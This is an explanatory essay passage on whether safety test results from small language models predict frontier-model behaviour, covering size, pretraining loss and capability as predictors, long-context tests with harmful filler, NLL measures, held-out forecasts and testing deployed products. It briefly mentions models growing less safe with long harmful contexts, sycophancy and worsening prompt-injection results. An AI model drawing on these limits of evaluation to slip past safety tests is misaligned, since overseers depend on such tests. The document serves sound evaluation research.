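Extrapolating a trend over model size requires knowing the sizes, and Zhang and colleagues had to leave all five closed models out of their size trends because the developers don't disclose parameter counts. Even published counts can be ambiguous. For mixture-of-experts models, the researchers used the total number of parameters rather than the number used for each token, which would have made some models appear much smaller.

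Size now explains less of the difference between new and old models, which makes it harder to predict a frontier model's behaviour from tests on small ones. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and lead author of the 2020 paper that made scaling laws well known, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. If better training recipes produce much of the gain, a small model trained with last year's recipe differs from this year's frontier model in both size and recipe, so a trend fitted to older models of increasing size doesn't extend to the new model.

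New methods can also behave differently at different scales. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes innovations that help little or even hurt in small training runs, but help more as runs get larger. In an example with made-up numbers, the mixture-of-experts design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. Davidson is writing about the pace of AI progress, but safety training could show the same pattern. A developer who tests defences on small models could discard one that works only in large models, or adopt one that fails in them.

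Pretraining loss, the average NLL that a base model reaches on new text, is one possible replacement for size, and can also be expressed as perplexity. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes it as a common measure for comparing developers and as a basis for shared safety standards. Comparing models by loss doesn't require their parameter counts, and loss reflects better algorithms as well as larger models. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's figures to start the comparison.

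Kaplan published Anthropic's figures in reply and agrees that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but points out that loss doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that follows. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than the thinking model o3, but scored 137 to o3's 149. Refusals and sycophancy are even harder to predict from loss, because so much of that behaviour comes from post-training, as the gap between DeepSeek-V3 and R1 showed.

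Measured capability is the remaining candidate predictor, but the robot-planning results count against it. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 planned equally well but differed greatly in safety. No single number seems able to capture all the differences between two developers' models, though size is still a usable predictor within one model family.

### What a defensible extrapolation needs

The test models should form one family with the same architecture, data and post-training, and follow the frontier model's recipe. A scaled-down copy of the current model is a better proxy than an older small model. The proxy should also be run in the same way as the frontier model. Thinking removed the effect of planted errors in the running-sum task, so results from a proxy that answers immediately are weak evidence of how a large model that reasons first will behave.

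The tester then needs results for every combination of size and length. Testing the small models at all lengths but the large one only at 1K would leave out the large model's results at longer lengths, which are the ones that matter in the invented grid. Two lengths are also too few to show a dip, a recovery or a sudden collapse. Testing every combination is feasible for open models. Four sizes at 1K, 4K, 16K, 64K and 256K tokens, with two kinds of filler and 1,000 trials in each cell, would take about 2.7 billion tokens, compared with 172 billion for Roig's document tests.

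Using both neutral and harmful filler helps separate the effect of context length from the effect of content. One set of contexts could keep the number of harmful examples fixed while adding neutral text, and another could keep the total length fixed while replacing neutral examples with harmful ones. Other kinds of bad content need separate tests, since false statements and random words showed opposite trends with model size.

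Detecting rare failures requires either many trials or a finer measure. If a model passes all 100 trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3%. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in 1,000 trials, but it would happen about 100 times a day in a product with a million daily conversations. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) of a harmful reply can reveal a change much earlier, while a pass/fail test still shows zero failures.

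NLL also has drawbacks here. It measures the probability of one exact wording, but a model can comply in countless ways, so the total risk is higher than the probability of any one reply. A thinking model's answer depends on reasoning that varies from run to run, which makes the probability of a fixed reply less informative. Many commercial services don't give outsiders these probabilities. It makes sense to report NLL alongside actual replies, and to check at a few points that lower NLL goes with more failures in those replies.

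Before relying on a fitted curve, the tester should use it to predict the results of a larger model left out of the fitting, as Qiao and colleagues did for long-range prediction. The tester should record the forecast before running the test. The check has to cover the longest contexts, because the forecast in the invented example was exact at 1K tokens but 12 points too low at 128K. Passing the check is encouraging, but if the held-out model has 70 billion parameters and the frontier model has many times more, the frontier forecast is still an extrapolation. Prompt injection results improved over a range of model sizes before they got worse, and two power laws that agree closely on the measured range can cross outside it.

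The remaining option is to test the deployed model at the lengths people use. A developer only has to run a frontier model to learn how a long context affects it, whereas learning how new training data would affect it requires training the model again. A thousand conversations of a million tokens each come to a billion tokens, under 1% of what Roig used. The test should also include the rest of the product, such as the instructions the company adds, any safety filter, and the software that deletes old reasoning or summarises the conversation when the window is full. Any of these can change what the model reads, and a small open model on a researcher's workstation has none of them.

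### Inferences that hold without a direct test

Results from small models can refute general claims. If a well-run experiment shows that a longer context makes a 7B model safer, then longer contexts don't always make models less safe, regardless of how frontier models behave. Small-model results can also show that a failure is possible and how it might work. Researchers traced the copying of swapped labels to particular attention heads in models of up to 8B parameters, so anyone with access to a larger model knows what to look for.

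Comparisons inside the tested range are also sound. If a developer has measured 1B, 8B and 70B models at 4K and 64K tokens, an estimate for a 30B model from the same family at 16K is an interpolation, and it would be badly wrong only if the curve had an unusual bump. Forecasts of average NLL a modest distance beyond the range are somewhat reliable, as long as the training data stays the same. Rankings of training datasets are slightly less reliable, since about a fifth of the pairs in Koh and colleagues' ranking test came out in the wrong order.

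Small models are also good for finding faults in the test itself. Running the test on one can show that the filler isn't neutral, that the marking rewards agreement, or that a format makes every answer random, and it costs far less than finding out on a frontier model. Sometimes the small model is the one people use, as with a small guard model, and then the results apply to it directly.

Tests on small models can't establish how often a frontier model will fail at 128K tokens, or which of two frontier models will be more reliable at that length. They also can't show that a failure is absent. If an 8B model becomes less safe as its context grows, that is a good reason to test the large model for the same problem. The large model still needs the test even if the 8B model stays safe, because the small model may have been unable to follow the pattern that would have made it less safe.
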